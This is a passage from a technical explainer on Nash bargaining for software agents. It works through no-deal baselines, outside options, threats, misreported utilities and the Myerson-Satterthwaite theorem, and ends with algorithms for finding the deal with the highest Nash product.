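We can check this with the earlier division in which A's utility is its share x and B's is √(1 − x). When p is 0.1, A gets 0.701 if A proposes and 0.631 if B does. When p is 0.01, A's shares in the same two cases are 0.670 and 0.663. The Nash solution gives A 0.667.

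So self-interested agents can arrive at the Nash solution without anyone imposing it, and the model also shows which no-deal payoffs they will measure their gains against. If they settle because waiting makes them worse off, these are their payoffs while they keep disagreeing, such as the incomes of the workers and the firm during a strike. If they settle because the talks might break down, these are their payoffs after a breakdown.

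When both impatience and the risk of a breakdown push agents to agree, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* sets agent i's no-deal payoff at λbᵢ/(λ + rᵢ), where λ is the rate at which talks break down, bᵢ is the agent's payoff after a breakdown, rᵢ is its discount rate, and endless disagreement pays 0. For example, if λ is 10 per cent, both agents discount at 5 per cent, and a breakdown would give agent 1 nothing and agent 2 a payoff of 0.3, then agent 2's no-deal payoff is 0.2 and it gets 0.6 of the unit being divided.

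These results treat the payoffs during a disagreement as fixed. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the agents choose how to act towards each other in each round without a deal, and found that the model can then have more than one equilibrium.

### Outside options

An outside option is the best an agent can get by leaving, for instance by dealing with someone else. If an agent can take this option whenever it likes, then in the same kind of model its value is not the right no-deal payoff, although economists studying wage negotiations have often used it that way.

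Suppose two equally patient agents divide one unit, and agent 2 can leave at any time for a payoff of 0.3. Without this option, agent 2 would get about half. Its threat to leave is not credible because it would get more by staying, so agent 1 can ignore the threat and the division does not change. If the option is worth 0.6, the threat is credible, but agent 1 only has to offer 0.6. The option therefore sets a minimum for agent 2's share. If it were used as the no-deal payoff instead, agent 2 would get the value of the option plus half of what remains.

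| Agent 2's outside option | Agent 2's share with the option as a floor | Agent 2's share with the option as its no-deal payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared two ways of modelling what a bargainer could get elsewhere. The usual convention uses this outside option as the bargainer's payoff for no agreement, while the alternative treats it only as a floor on what the bargainer will accept. The paper reported that the floor predicted outcomes well compared with the convention.

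The right-hand column is correct only when chance ends the talks and agent 2 then falls back on its option. As Osborne explains, a higher breakdown payoff always helps an agent, even when it is below what the agent would get from a deal, because it makes refusing less risky. So how a third party's offer counts depends on whether the agent would choose to leave the talks for it or would take it only if chance ended them.

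The floor result also depends on when an agent can leave. It holds if an agent can leave only after refusing a proposal, which gives the other side a last chance to keep it. Shaked found that if an agent can instead leave after the other side refuses its proposal, there are several equilibria, which differ in whether the other side believes the threat that an offer is final. A designer who wants a predictable result should specify in the protocol when agents can leave.

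For the designer this means recording two numbers for each agent, a no-deal payoff dᵢ and an outside option eᵢ. The rule becomes:

maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) over all feasible deals with u₁ ≥ e₁ and u₂ ≥ e₂.

In the four-deal example, suppose that A's 7 is an offer from a third party that A can accept at any time, and that A still gets 2 while it negotiates with B. The offer rules out R and T, but gains are still measured from 2 for A and 1 for B. Q's product of gains is 30, compared with 12 for the other remaining deal, so Q is chosen and A gets 8 instead of 14.

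### Choosing a baseline for software agents

A designer still has to decide what payoffs two programs would get if they kept disagreeing. Treutlein gives a game in which the common choices for these payoffs lead to very different deals. The game's payoffs to agents 1 and 2, with our names for the actions, are as follows:

| | Agent 2 helps | Agent 2 works alone | Agent 2 sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
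| Agent 1 helps | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| Agent 1 works alone | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

The agents can agree on any pair of actions, or on a lottery over them.

The simplest baseline is the status quo. Anyone can observe it, and it is the right choice if it would continue during a disagreement. But if two scheduling agents have a timetable that expires tonight, their payoffs under it are a poor guide to what they will get tomorrow without a deal.

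A designer who can run the agents could switch off their negotiation and record how well each one does. This measures what would actually happen without a deal, including any mistakes the agents make. But the result depends on how each owner trained its agent, and an owner who expects the test has a reason to train an agent that makes the others do badly when there is no deal.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no agent could do better by changing only its own action. Using its payoffs as the baseline doesn't depend on any particular program or require an agent to commit to an action it would rather not take. In the game above, working alone gives each agent a higher payoff than its other actions, whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to work alone, with payoffs (3, 3). With that baseline, the Nash solution is (4, 4), where both help. But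 many games have several equilibria, and the agents may disagree about which to use as the baseline.

An agent's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Calculating it doesn't require predicting the other agents' behaviour, which is useful when the agents come from different developers and know little about each other. But it assumes the others will do whatever harms the agent most. In the game above, agent 1 can guarantee only −3, because agent 2 might sabotage it, while agent 2 can guarantee 3. With (−3, 3) as the no-agreement payoffs, the Nash solution is (2, 5), in which agent 1 helps and agent 2 works alone. Agent 1 would have done better without negotiating. It does worse because its security level allows for sabotage that agent 2 never threatened and that would have lowered agent 2's own payoff by 1.

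The best deal with a third party is easy to value if there is a firm offer. That value should usually set a minimum for the agent's payoff without changing the no-deal point, according to the argument about outside options.

For most pairs of software agents, the most defensible baseline is a forecast of what they would do without a deal, as long as each would choose those actions for its own benefit. Comparing the forecast with an equilibrium is a good way to check it. If a program's action in the test lowers its own payoff and harms the other agent, the action is probably a threat.

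### When agents choose their threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory by letting the agents set the no-deal point themselves. In his model, each agent first commits to a threat, the action it will take if they don't agree. The agents then state their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise, both carry out their threats.

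Taken alone, the second stage has many equilibria, because any two demands that exactly use up what is available are best responses to each other. Nash dealt with this by making the agents slightly unsure which pairs of demands are feasible, so that asking for a little more raises the chance of no deal. As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium that leaves some chance of agreement converges to the Nash solution. Each agent can therefore predict which deal any pair of threats will lead to and choose its threat accordingly. Nash proved that this game has an equilibrium and that all of its equilibria lead to the same deal.

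In the game above, agent 2 threatens sabotage and agent 1 has no better threat than working alone, so the no-deal point is (−3, 2). The Nash solution is then a lottery with a one-in-four chance that both agents help and a three-in-four chance that only agent 1 does. This gives agent 1 an expected utility of 2.5 and agent 2 an expected utility of 4.75. Compared with both working alone, carrying out the sabotage would lower agent 2's utility by one and agent 1's by six. Because of the threat, agent 1 accepts less than the 3 it would get if neither agent could make threats or deals. When utility is transferable, the formula for u₁ shows that a threat improves an agent's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other agent more than the agent making it.

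The usual objection is that this rewards the power to harm. Treutlein argues that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and so should not measure their gains against a threat that the other side made to get a better deal. He also points out that the model requires agents to commit to actions they would not want to take. If the talks failed, agent 2 would be better off working alone than carrying out its sabotage. Such commitments are hard for people to make credible but may be easier for programs, for example if the other side can inspect the code that will run when talks fail.

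Predictions of what agents will do have to include even objectionable threats if agents can commit to them, because those threats will affect the deals they reach. But a designer choosing a rule for agents to follow can exclude threats, and has good reasons to do so. Variable threats would give every owner an incentive to equip its agent for sabotage, and the agents would carry it out whenever talks failed by accident. Excluding threats requires a view of what the agents would have done otherwise, since, as Treutlein notes, the line between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome one treats as the default.

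### More than two agents

Rubinstein's result does not extend to three agents. In Shaked's example, three agents take turns proposing a division, which takes effect only if both of the others accept it. Any division can be an equilibrium if δ is at least one half. If a proposer asks for more than the agents expected it to get, all three switch to expecting that one of the others, who was offered less than half, will get the whole unit in the next round. That agent refuses, so the proposer gains nothing by asking for more.

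If the agents ignore the history of the talks and always use the same strategy, only one equilibrium remains, with shares in the proportions 1 : δ : δ². When δ is 0.9, the shares are 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299. As δ approaches 1, they become equal, as under Nash's rule. Osborne doubts that this is clearly the right equilibrium. The Nash product is therefore less well supported as a prediction in larger groups, although Lensberg's argument from stability still supports it as a recommendation.

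"No agreement" is also harder to define with more than two agents. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* discusses a seller with one item and two possible buyers. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller, 3 to buyer H and 1 to buyer L. If the talks with H fail, the seller can turn to L. An even split with L would bring the seller 0.5, and with that as the seller's no-deal payoff, the Nash price for H is 1.75. But L might offer almost 1 to avoid losing the item to H, and with a no-deal payoff of 1, the price for H is 2. If the seller can turn to L at any time, L's offer only sets a minimum price, and H pays 1.5, an even split of 3. What L would pay also depends on what the seller could get from H, so neither pair can set its no-deal payoffs without considering the other. The outcome depends heavily on how and when the agents can communicate, such as whether the seller announces a price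 to both buyers or telephones them one at a time.

The same circularity arises whenever several pairs negotiate at once. Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy agents handle it by updating their baselines iteratively.

Another difficulty is that a deal between some agents can harm the rest. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 when each pursues its own goals. Agents 1 and 2 can instead pursue a goal they share, which gives them 8 each but leaves agent 3 with 5. If the no-deal point is (5, 5, 15), the Nash solution is (6, 6, 17), so agents 1 and 2 would do better to leave and work as a pair. No other deal that gives agent 3 at least 15 would keep them either, because at least one of them would get less than 8. The problem is that agent 3's no-deal payoff of 15 depends on the other two not pairing up.

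Treutlein suggests a baseline that takes such pairs into account without allowing threats. Each agent's no-deal payoff is the best it can get if the others make the compromises among themselves that are worst for it, provided those compromises are Pareto-optimal for the agents making them. In the example, this lowers agent 3's no-deal payoff from 15 to 5, which allows a deal that no subgroup would leave, such as (8, 8, 5). But even with this baseline, agents 1 and 2 would rather leave the Nash solution, which is (7, 7, 11) with no-deal payoffs of (5, 5, 5).

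One remedy is to treat a subgroup's own deal like an outside option and rule out any agreement that the subgroup would leave. Treutlein proves that at least one agreement always remains if each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the agents, but in other games there may be none. In *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, every set of agents instead chooses a joint threat. When utility is transferable, the paper's axioms lead to a settlement closely related to the Shapley value, which gives each agent the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the group could form.

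## Obtaining utilities when agents can hide or misstate them

To apply the Nash rule, a designer needs each agent's no-deal payoff and its utility for every deal under consideration. The designer cannot observe these numbers directly, and must get them from the agent or its owner, or infer them from the agent's behaviour. An agent that knows how the rule will use the numbers may gain by supplying false ones.

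### Why a ranking is not enough

In the four-deal example, A's utilities are 14 for P, 8 for Q, 5 for T and 4 for R, and 2 without a deal. Suppose A's utilities for the four deals were 14, 4, 3.5 and 3 instead. A would still rank the deals in the same order, and only its attitude to gambles would be different. But Q's Nash product would fall from 30 to 10 while P's stayed at 12, so the rule would pick P.

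Changing to another bargaining rule doesn't help much. Kıbrıs presents Lloyd Shapley's 1969 result that when two agents choose from a continuous range of deals, a rule that uses only their rankings must either let one agent dictate the deal or always choose no deal. To see why, suppose the agents' utilities add up to 1 at every Pareto-optimal deal. Now replace u₁ with √u₁ and u₂ with 1 − √(1 − u₂). The new utilities still add up to 1 at those deals, so the bargaining problem is the same and the rule must pick the same pair of utilities. But the rankings haven't changed either, so it must also pick the same deal. It can't choose (0.25, 0.75), because that deal is now worth (0.5, 0.5). Only (1, 0), (0, 1) and the no-deal point (0, 0) are unchanged. Shapley's result does not cover short lists of deals or groups of three or more agents, for which some rules do work from rankings alone.

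Each agent's no-deal payoff must be on the same scale as that agent's utilities for the deals, although A and B don't need to share a scale. A designer who takes the payoff and the utilities from different sources must therefore convert them to one scale.

### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to obtain utilities is to write down a scoring function. For example, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition gives its agents predefined utility functions. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes this competition as a standard test for negotiation programs. A predefined score is exact, but it may not match what the agent's owner wants. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often replace a rare reward, such as one for completing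 a task, with a hand-made score that gives credit for progress. The score may rank outcomes correctly but misstate how much better one is than another, which is enough to change the deal.

A learned value function is an agent's own estimate of how well it will do from a given position, such as its estimated chance of winning in Diplomacy. Developers of language models also fit reward functions to people's choices between pairs of answers, and Gupta and colleagues warn that this can distort the scale too. Errors matter most when a gain is small. B's true gain from P is only 1, so overestimating B's utility for P by more than 1.5 makes the rule choose P. Underestimating B's utility for Q by 1.5 leaves Q with a product of 21, which is still the highest.

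An agent can infer something about another agent's utilities from its offers and refusals, even if the other agent reveals nothing else. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, built agents that do this in a game where three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has private values for the other colours, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. The agents start with every possible set of values and discard those that contradict what the other players accept or refuse. Groups of these agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, groups of people achieved 59 per cent.

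The inference assumes that a player accepts any trade that makes it immediately better off. Suppose a player refuses to give up a blue chip for a green one worth $0.50. The agent concludes that the blue chip is worth at least $0.50 to that player. If it is worth $0.30 and the player is holding out for two green chips, the agent has permanently ruled out the true value. These agents played only with copies of themselves, so their results provide little evidence of how the method would cope with opponents who hold out.

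Bargainers may also differ in how costly they think a failure to agree would be. The Zeuthen-Harsanyi theory of bargaining, which many economists regard as a second justification for the Nash solution, assumes that both bargainers perceive the costs of disagreement identically. Crawford (1980) showed in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining* that small departures from this assumption can drastically change the theory's conclusions.

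A designer can also ask the agent to compare outcomes. This suits people, and language models acting for them, who may know what they want but struggle to put a number on it. Comparing guaranteed outcomes yields only a ranking, so some questions must involve gambles. For example, the designer can ask A what chance of P, with no deal otherwise, would be as good as a guarantee of Q. If no deal counts as 0 and P as 1, A's answer is its utility for Q. Honest answers would be 1/2 for Q, 1/4 for T and 1/6 for R, and the Nash rule can use them directly. Noisy or inconsistent answers add error, which more questions can reduce. More questions do not help if the agent is lying. A would get its favourite deal by answering 1/6 for Q, 1/8 for T and 1/12 for R.

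### False claims about the four deals

A can get the same result with a single lie, by claiming that its no-deal payoff is 7 when it is really 2. The rule then picks P, and A gets 14 instead of 8. B can also gain by lying about its no-deal payoff, which is really 1. If B claims 6.5 and A is honest, R is the only agreement that gives B more than it claims to get without a deal, so the rule picks R and B gets 8 instead of 6.

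If both agents lie, no deal meets both claims, because P, Q and T each give B less than 6.5 and R gives A less than 7. The agents therefore lose Q, which would have given them gains of 6 and 5. The table shows the true utilities of A and B in each case.

| | B reports 1 honestly | B claims 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A reports 2 honestly | Q: (8, 6) | R: (4, 8) |
| A claims 7 | P: (14, 2) | No deal: (2, 1) |

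Each agent does best to lie if the other is honest and to be honest if the other lies, so an agent that can commit to lying first has the advantage. If neither can, one equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with A lying two thirds of the time and B three quarters. The talks then fail half the time, and A averages 5 and B 3.3, compared with 8 and 6 if both were honest.

Treating a claimed alternative as an outside option, which sets only a minimum for the deal, doesn't remove the temptation to lie about it. A could falsely claim to have an offer worth 9 from someone else, and P would then be the only agreement that meets A's minimum.

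### When lying leads to a predictable deal

Economists have studied games in which agents report utility functions and the Nash rule, or another rule, chooses an agreement based on the reports. The best-known result is from Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979). Gómez explains in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (2003) that it covers two agents who divide a single good that both want more of, and who may report only concave utility functions, which are those of risk-neutral or risk-averse agents. Under the Nash rule, each agent does best to report the least risk-averse function allowed, whatever the other agent reports. For a single good, that function is a straight line, so both agents report the same function and each gets half.

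In the earlier division of one unit, B's true utility is the square root of its share. If B reports this honestly, it gets only a third, because the Nash rule gives a cautious agent less. B can get half by reporting a linear utility instead. A's utility is already linear, so A can't do better by lying.

Without the limit on reports, there can be many equilibria. In Gómez's model, agents can also claim to like risk, and a coin toss decides who gets the whole good if the reports don't produce a convex feasible set. The Nash rule always gives an agent at least half of its highest reported utility, so an agent that claims to need 0.6 of the good to reach half its maximum utility is demanding 0.6. In the division between A and B, B's equilibrium share can then be anything from a quarter to a half. An agent that can commit to its report first can choose its preferred division from this range. A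 designer who controls the form of the reports can avoid this by accepting only concave functions.

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) extended the analysis to two agents dividing several goods. The agents report concave, increasing utility functions and rules for breaking ties. Sobel compared this reporting game with a market in which each agent starts with half of every good, trades at posted prices that match supply to demand, and cannot ask for more of a good than exists. He proved that any allocation the market could reach under the agents' true utilities is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game. The result holds for a class of bargaining solutions that includes those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky.

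*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) notes that the reporting game can also have worse equilibria, whose outcomes may not even be Pareto-optimal. But if two agents reach an equilibrium by reporting linear utilities, the outcome is always one that trading at posted prices could have produced. Kıbrıs extends this result to larger groups, provided that every agent prefers having some of every good to missing one entirely.

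In all these games, everyone knows what happens without a deal, such as each agent keeping the goods it started with. Agents can misstate how much they value a deal, but they can't invent an offer from a third party, which A might do in the four-deal example.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study trade between a seller who owns one indivisible object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows its own value for the object but not the other's, so neither knows whether a deal is worth making. The two values are independent random variables, with positive probability density over an interval [a₁, b₁] for the seller and [a₂, b₂] for the buyer. Both traders are risk-neutral, and each one's utility is its money plus its value for the object if it has the object.

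The theorem states that if the interiors of the two intervals overlap, no trading mechanism can have all four of these properties:

- Efficient: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and never when the seller does.
- Voluntary: each trader, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as with no trade.
- Truthful: each trader maximises its expected gain by reporting its true value, if the other does the same.
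- Budget-balanced: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no outside subsidy.

Dropping the requirement of truthfulness does not make efficient trade possible. If traders reach an equilibrium in any bargaining game that allows bluffing, a mediator could produce the same outcome by asking both for their true values, working out how each would have bluffed, and carrying out the result. Neither trader would have a reason to lie to the mediator, because the mediator already bluffs for each of them in the way that serves that trader best. Economists call this the revelation principle. If some game of bluffing led to efficient trade, a truthful mechanism would too, and the theorem rules that out.

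A simple case shows where the conflict comes from. Both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer with value v who claimed a slightly lower value, v − ε, would get the object as often and pay as much as a buyer whose value really is v − ε, but would gain an extra ε each time it got the object. To keep the buyer honest, the mechanism must therefore give it an expected gain that exceeds the other buyer's by at least ε times the chance of getting the object. If trade is efficient, that chance is about v, the probability that the seller's value is lower. Adding up these amounts from 0 to v gives the buyer an expected gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible values of v. By the same argument, sellers must gain at least 1/6 on average. Together the traders need at least 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply at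 least another 1/6.

When the buyer's and seller's values are known, the Nash solution is to trade at the midpoint between them whenever the buyer's value is higher. This rule is efficient, voluntary and budget-balanced, so by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem it can't also give both sides an incentive to report private values truthfully. A general rule for AI agents would have to handle simple sales like this one, so it can't have all four properties either when values are private.

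The theorem's result can fail when its conditions do not hold. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both agree is then efficient, voluntary, truthful and budget-balanced. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2015) drop the assumption that utility is the object's value plus money, and find that efficient trade is generally possible if the traders' utility functions do not respond too strongly to their private information.

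### Verification, disclosure and partial efficiency

Verification limits what agents can claim. If A says that a third party has offered it a deal worth 7, the designer can demand a signed offer and otherwise use 2 as A's no-deal payoff, in which case the rule still selects Q. Verification works best for outside offers and for no-deal payoffs that the designer can measure by running the agents. It is much harder to check how much an agent values a deal.

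A mediator could in principle go further and read each software agent's source code or objective. If this revealed the agents' true utilities, they would no longer be private and the theorem would not apply. A written scoring function is easy to read, but utilities are not listed in a trained network's weights. An owner can also program an agent with false utilities. If A's owner programs it to measure its gains from 7, anyone who inspects the code will find an agent that correctly reports its programmed no-deal payoff of 7. Disclosure would then make the owner's false claim more convincing. To prevent this, the mediator would have to verify what the owner wants as well as what the program computes. Some owners will also refuse to disclose their objectives for privacy reasons.

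Another response is to accept that some good deals will fail. In the case where both values lie between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best feasible mechanism trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a game that achieves this. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the average, which is the Nash solution for the values they state. In equilibrium, a seller with value v₁ asks for (2/3)v₁ + 1/4 and a buyer with value v₂ offers (2/3)v₂ + 1/12. If their values are 0.3 and 0.5, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers 0.417 and they miss a worthwhile trade. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones, and the traders still get 84 per cent of the possible gains. Here, applying the Nash rule to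 dishonest reports does as well as any voluntary mechanism without a subsidy.

That equilibrium requires each trader to know how the other's value is distributed and to calculate how much to exaggerate. A price fixed in advance is simpler. The traders either accept or refuse it, and neither can gain by answering dishonestly. In the same example, a price of 0.5 gives them 75 per cent of the possible gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, traders can get at least half of the possible gains with a fixed price.

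Designers can also give up one of the other properties. A platform could pay the subsidy, or a company that owns both agents could require them to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, whose mechanisms are efficient, truthful and budget-balanced but leave some participants expecting to lose.

### Bargaining from preferred directions

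Gupta and colleagues study what a mediator can do without knowing any agent's utilities. In their model, a deal is a point in a space, such as a division of a fund among several stocks. At any point, the mediator can learn the direction in which each agent would most like to move, but not how strongly it wants to. The mediator can estimate this direction by proposing small changes and asking each agent whether it prefers them.

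They prove that no algorithm with only this information can find the Nash solution in every game that meets the usual assumptions, and that the same is true of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The assumptions are that the space of deals is convex, that the Pareto-optimal deals lie in its interior, and that each agent's cost (the negative of its utility) is a smooth convex function.

The proof compares two games that look identical to the mediator. Suppose a deal is a number x between 0 and 1. Agent 1's cost is x², agent 2's is (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 without a deal. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both x = 0.5. Now change agent 1's cost to x⁴. Agent 1 still wants to move towards 0 and agent 2 towards 1, so a deterministic algorithm receives the same answers and must return the same deal. But the Nash solution is now about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution about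 0.62, so an algorithm that was right in the original game is wrong in this one. Changes of this kind multiply the slope of an agent's cost by a positive number that the mediator never sees, and the general proof applies the same argument to any game in which such a change moves the solution.

Their alternative is the Direction-based Bargaining Solution, or DiBS. Simply adding up the preferred directions would not work, because in the example they cancel out everywhere between 0 and 1 and the mediator would stop wherever it started. DiBS therefore gives more weight to agents that are further from their favourite deal. From the current deal x, the mediator moves to

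x + α × (|x − x₁*| g₁ + |x − x₂*| g₂),

where xᵢ* is agent i's favourite deal, gᵢ is its preferred direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the step. With more agents, the sum has one term for each. In the example, the weights are x and 1 − x, so the process settles at 0.5 with either cost function for agent 1.

Gupta and colleagues prove that DiBS treats the agents symmetrically and that applying any smooth, strictly increasing function to an agent's utilities does not change the result. If the costs are strictly convex, the agreement is Pareto-optimal. If DiBS has only one resting point, it also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their proof that DiBS converges requires strongly convex costs whose slopes don't change too abruptly.

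DiBS avoids Shapley's result because it uses distances between the deals themselves. Those distances depend on how the designer describes a deal. If a deal has a price and a delivery date, measuring the price in cents instead of dollars can change the outcome. The formula also leaves out the no-deal point. If agent 1's cost without a deal were 0.2 instead of 1, it would veto x = 0.5, which costs it 0.25. The agents would then end up with no deal, although both would gain from any x between 0 and about 0.45.

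In one of two tests, Gupta and colleagues had ten agents choose positions on a plane. Each agent wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group and further from the other group. DiBS, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky all produced reasonable formations. The researchers then squared one group's costs, keeping their signs, to imitate exaggeration. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky formations shifted heavily in that group's favour, while the DiBS formation stayed balanced.

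In the other test, a mediator divided a fund among 5 to 50 stocks for ten simulated investors, using only their answers to comparisons. Across 100 random scenarios for each number of stocks, more comparisons brought the result closer to the one DiBS reached with exact directions, and more stocks made it less accurate. Even with few comparisons, the median result was closer to that target than the starting portfolio was, though this is a weak standard.

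DiBS protects against exaggerated utilities, but an agent can still gain by misrepresenting which deal it likes best. Suppose agent 1's favourite deal is 0.4 and agent 2's is 1. If both are honest, DiBS chooses 0.7. If agent 1 acts as though its favourite were 0, DiBS chooses 0.5, which is closer to agent 1's true favourite.

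## Finding the deal with the highest Nash product

Once the no-deal payoffs and the utilities are known, a designer still has to find the deal with the highest Nash product. If there are only a few possible deals, a program can score them all. When a deal combines many separate choices, or the agents can mix deals in a lottery, there are too many possibilities to score one by one, so the program needs a way to improve on its starting point.

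### Scoring a short list

A program can handle a short list in four steps.

1. Subtract each agent's no-deal payoff from its utility for each deal.
2. Drop every deal that gives some agent a negative gain or less than its outside option.
3. Multiply the gains from each remaining deal.
4. Keep the deal with the highest product, and apply a tie-breaking rule if several deals share it.

The work grows in proportion to the number of deals, so even a million deals are no trouble for an ordinary computer.

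Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game that researchers often use to test negotiation programs, has few enough possible deals that a program can check them all. Two players divide a pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 over the whole pool. Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls, which can be divided in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 ways. Player 1 values a book at 4, a hat at 3 and a ball at 0. Player 2 values a book at 1, a hat at 0 and a ball at 3. The division with the highest Nash product gives the book and hats to player 1 and the balls to player 2. They score 10 and 9, and both would score 0 without a deal, so the Nash product is 10 × 9 = 90. No pool in the game allows more than 36 divisions, so the game is hard only because the players can't see each other's values.

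Two deals can tie for the highest Nash product. In the four-deal example, P and T would tie at 12 if Q and R became unavailable. Dividing each agent's gains by the most it could gain from either deal turns P into (1, 0.25) and T into (0.25, 1). These are mirror images, so a rule that ignores units and treats the agents alike gives no basis for choosing between them. The same happens whenever two agents have only two deals to choose from and the deals have equal products. The designer can break the tie with a coin toss or a fixed order of deals that everyone knows in advance. If each agent runs its own search, both need to use the same order and the same rounding, or they may choose different deals.

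### Lists, convexity and lotteries

Nash's theorem assumes a convex feasible set, and a list of separate deals isn't convex. In the tie between P and T, for example, rescaling the utilities makes the problem symmetric, so the symmetry axiom requires an outcome with equal utilities. Only the no-deal outcome has equal utilities, and it isn't Pareto-optimal. So no rule that always picks a single outcome can satisfy all four axioms on every list. One solution is for the rule to return every deal with the highest product, and to make the final choice another way. *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite* (Mariotti, 2005) is part of a line of work that gives Nash's rule an axiomatic basis in such cases.

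The other option is to allow lotteries, which let the agents reach expected payoffs between those of the individual deals. A coin toss between P and T has a Nash product of 18.75, compared with 12 for either deal alone.

A lottery can also beat a deal that wins outright, as the mix of one eighth P and seven eighths Q did earlier. To find that mix, suppose the agents carry out P with probability q and Q otherwise. A's expected gain is 6 + 6q and B's is 5 − 4q, so the product is

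(6 + 6q)(5 − 4q) = 30 + 6q − 24q²,

which peaks at q = 1/8. The product there is 30.375, against 30 for Q. That is an improvement of barely one per cent, and the agents could sensibly take Q and skip the draw. Lotteries are worth the trouble when the list has a hole where the compromise should be, as it does with only P and T.

For two agents, the best lottery never needs more than two deals, because the Pareto-optimal edge of the filled-in set consists of straight lines between pairs of deals. A program can therefore solve each pair as above. For n agents, the best lottery may need n deals, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check.

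Lotteries also change the second step of the procedure, because a deal that one agent would reject on its own can be part of a lottery that both should accept. Take the fifth deal from earlier, worth 20 to A and 0 to B, who would get 1 without a deal. The program should drop this deal if it has to pick a single deal from the list. But a lottery with a one-in-six chance of this deal and a five-in-six chance of Q gives expected gains of 8 and 4, for a product of 32, which no lottery over the original four deals can match. B should accept this lottery before the draw. If the draw picks the fifth deal, B would rather have no deal, so the lottery works only if B can't back out afterwards.

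Lotteries may have to be ruled out because an agent can walk away after seeing the result, or because there is no random source that neither side can predict or influence. If a developer's hand-made score only ranks outcomes, averaging it over a lottery is also meaningless. And some owners have to justify the outcome itself, which they can't do by saying it was drawn at random. Agents that deal with each other every day can sometimes get the same effect without a draw by using P one day in eight, as long as their utilities add up over days and both keep to the plan until P is due.

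De Jonge's *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces* takes a different approach to lists, which he first proposed with Zhang in 2020. It treats the negotiation as a one-shot game about how far to concede, called the concession game, and takes one of the game's equilibria as the solution. In a simple game of this kind using the four deals, each agent names the lowest utility it will accept, and they get no deal if nothing on the list satisfies both. Q is an equilibrium because A can do no better than ask for 8 if B insists on 6, and B can do no better than ask for 6 if A insists on 8. But P is also an equilibrium, with A asking for 14 and B for 2, and so is R. The agents therefore still need a rule for choosing among the equilibria, where they could otherwise have used the Nash product to choose a deal.

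De Jonge motivates the new solution by pointing out that classical ones assume a continuous space of outcomes. Mariotti had already extended Nash's theory to finite lists of outcomes, so the continuity assumption alone is not a reason to abandon the Nash product. A better reason is that the concession game is suited to an agent deciding how far to give way to an opponent it doesn't control, while the Nash product suits a designer or mediator who chooses for both agents.

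### Climbing the log Nash product

If five agents each have ten possible actions, there are 100,000 joint plans, and the best lottery might mix any five of them. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) finds the lottery by starting with any mixture of plans and improving it step by step.

They do not climb the Nash product itself. As a function of the lottery's probabilities it is not concave, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph can pass above the graph, and standard solvers struggle with such functions. They use its logarithm instead:

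g(x) = log(u₁(x) − d₁) + … + log(u_N(x) − d_N),

where x is the list of probabilities, one for each deal, and uᵢ(x) is agent i's expected utility. The logarithm rises whenever the product rises, so both have the same best lottery. Each expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of the deals, so it changes in a straight line as the probabilities change. The logarithm of such a quantity is concave, and so is a sum of these logarithms. A concave function has no false peaks, so a program that keeps going uphill can't get stuck below the top.

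The method, projected gradient ascent, repeats a simple loop.

1. Start with equal probabilities for all deals.
2. Work out each agent's expected gain from the current lottery.
3. Score each deal by dividing each agent's gain from it by that agent's expected gain, and adding up the results. This score measures how fast g rises if the deal becomes more likely.
4. Add a multiple of each deal's score to its probability.
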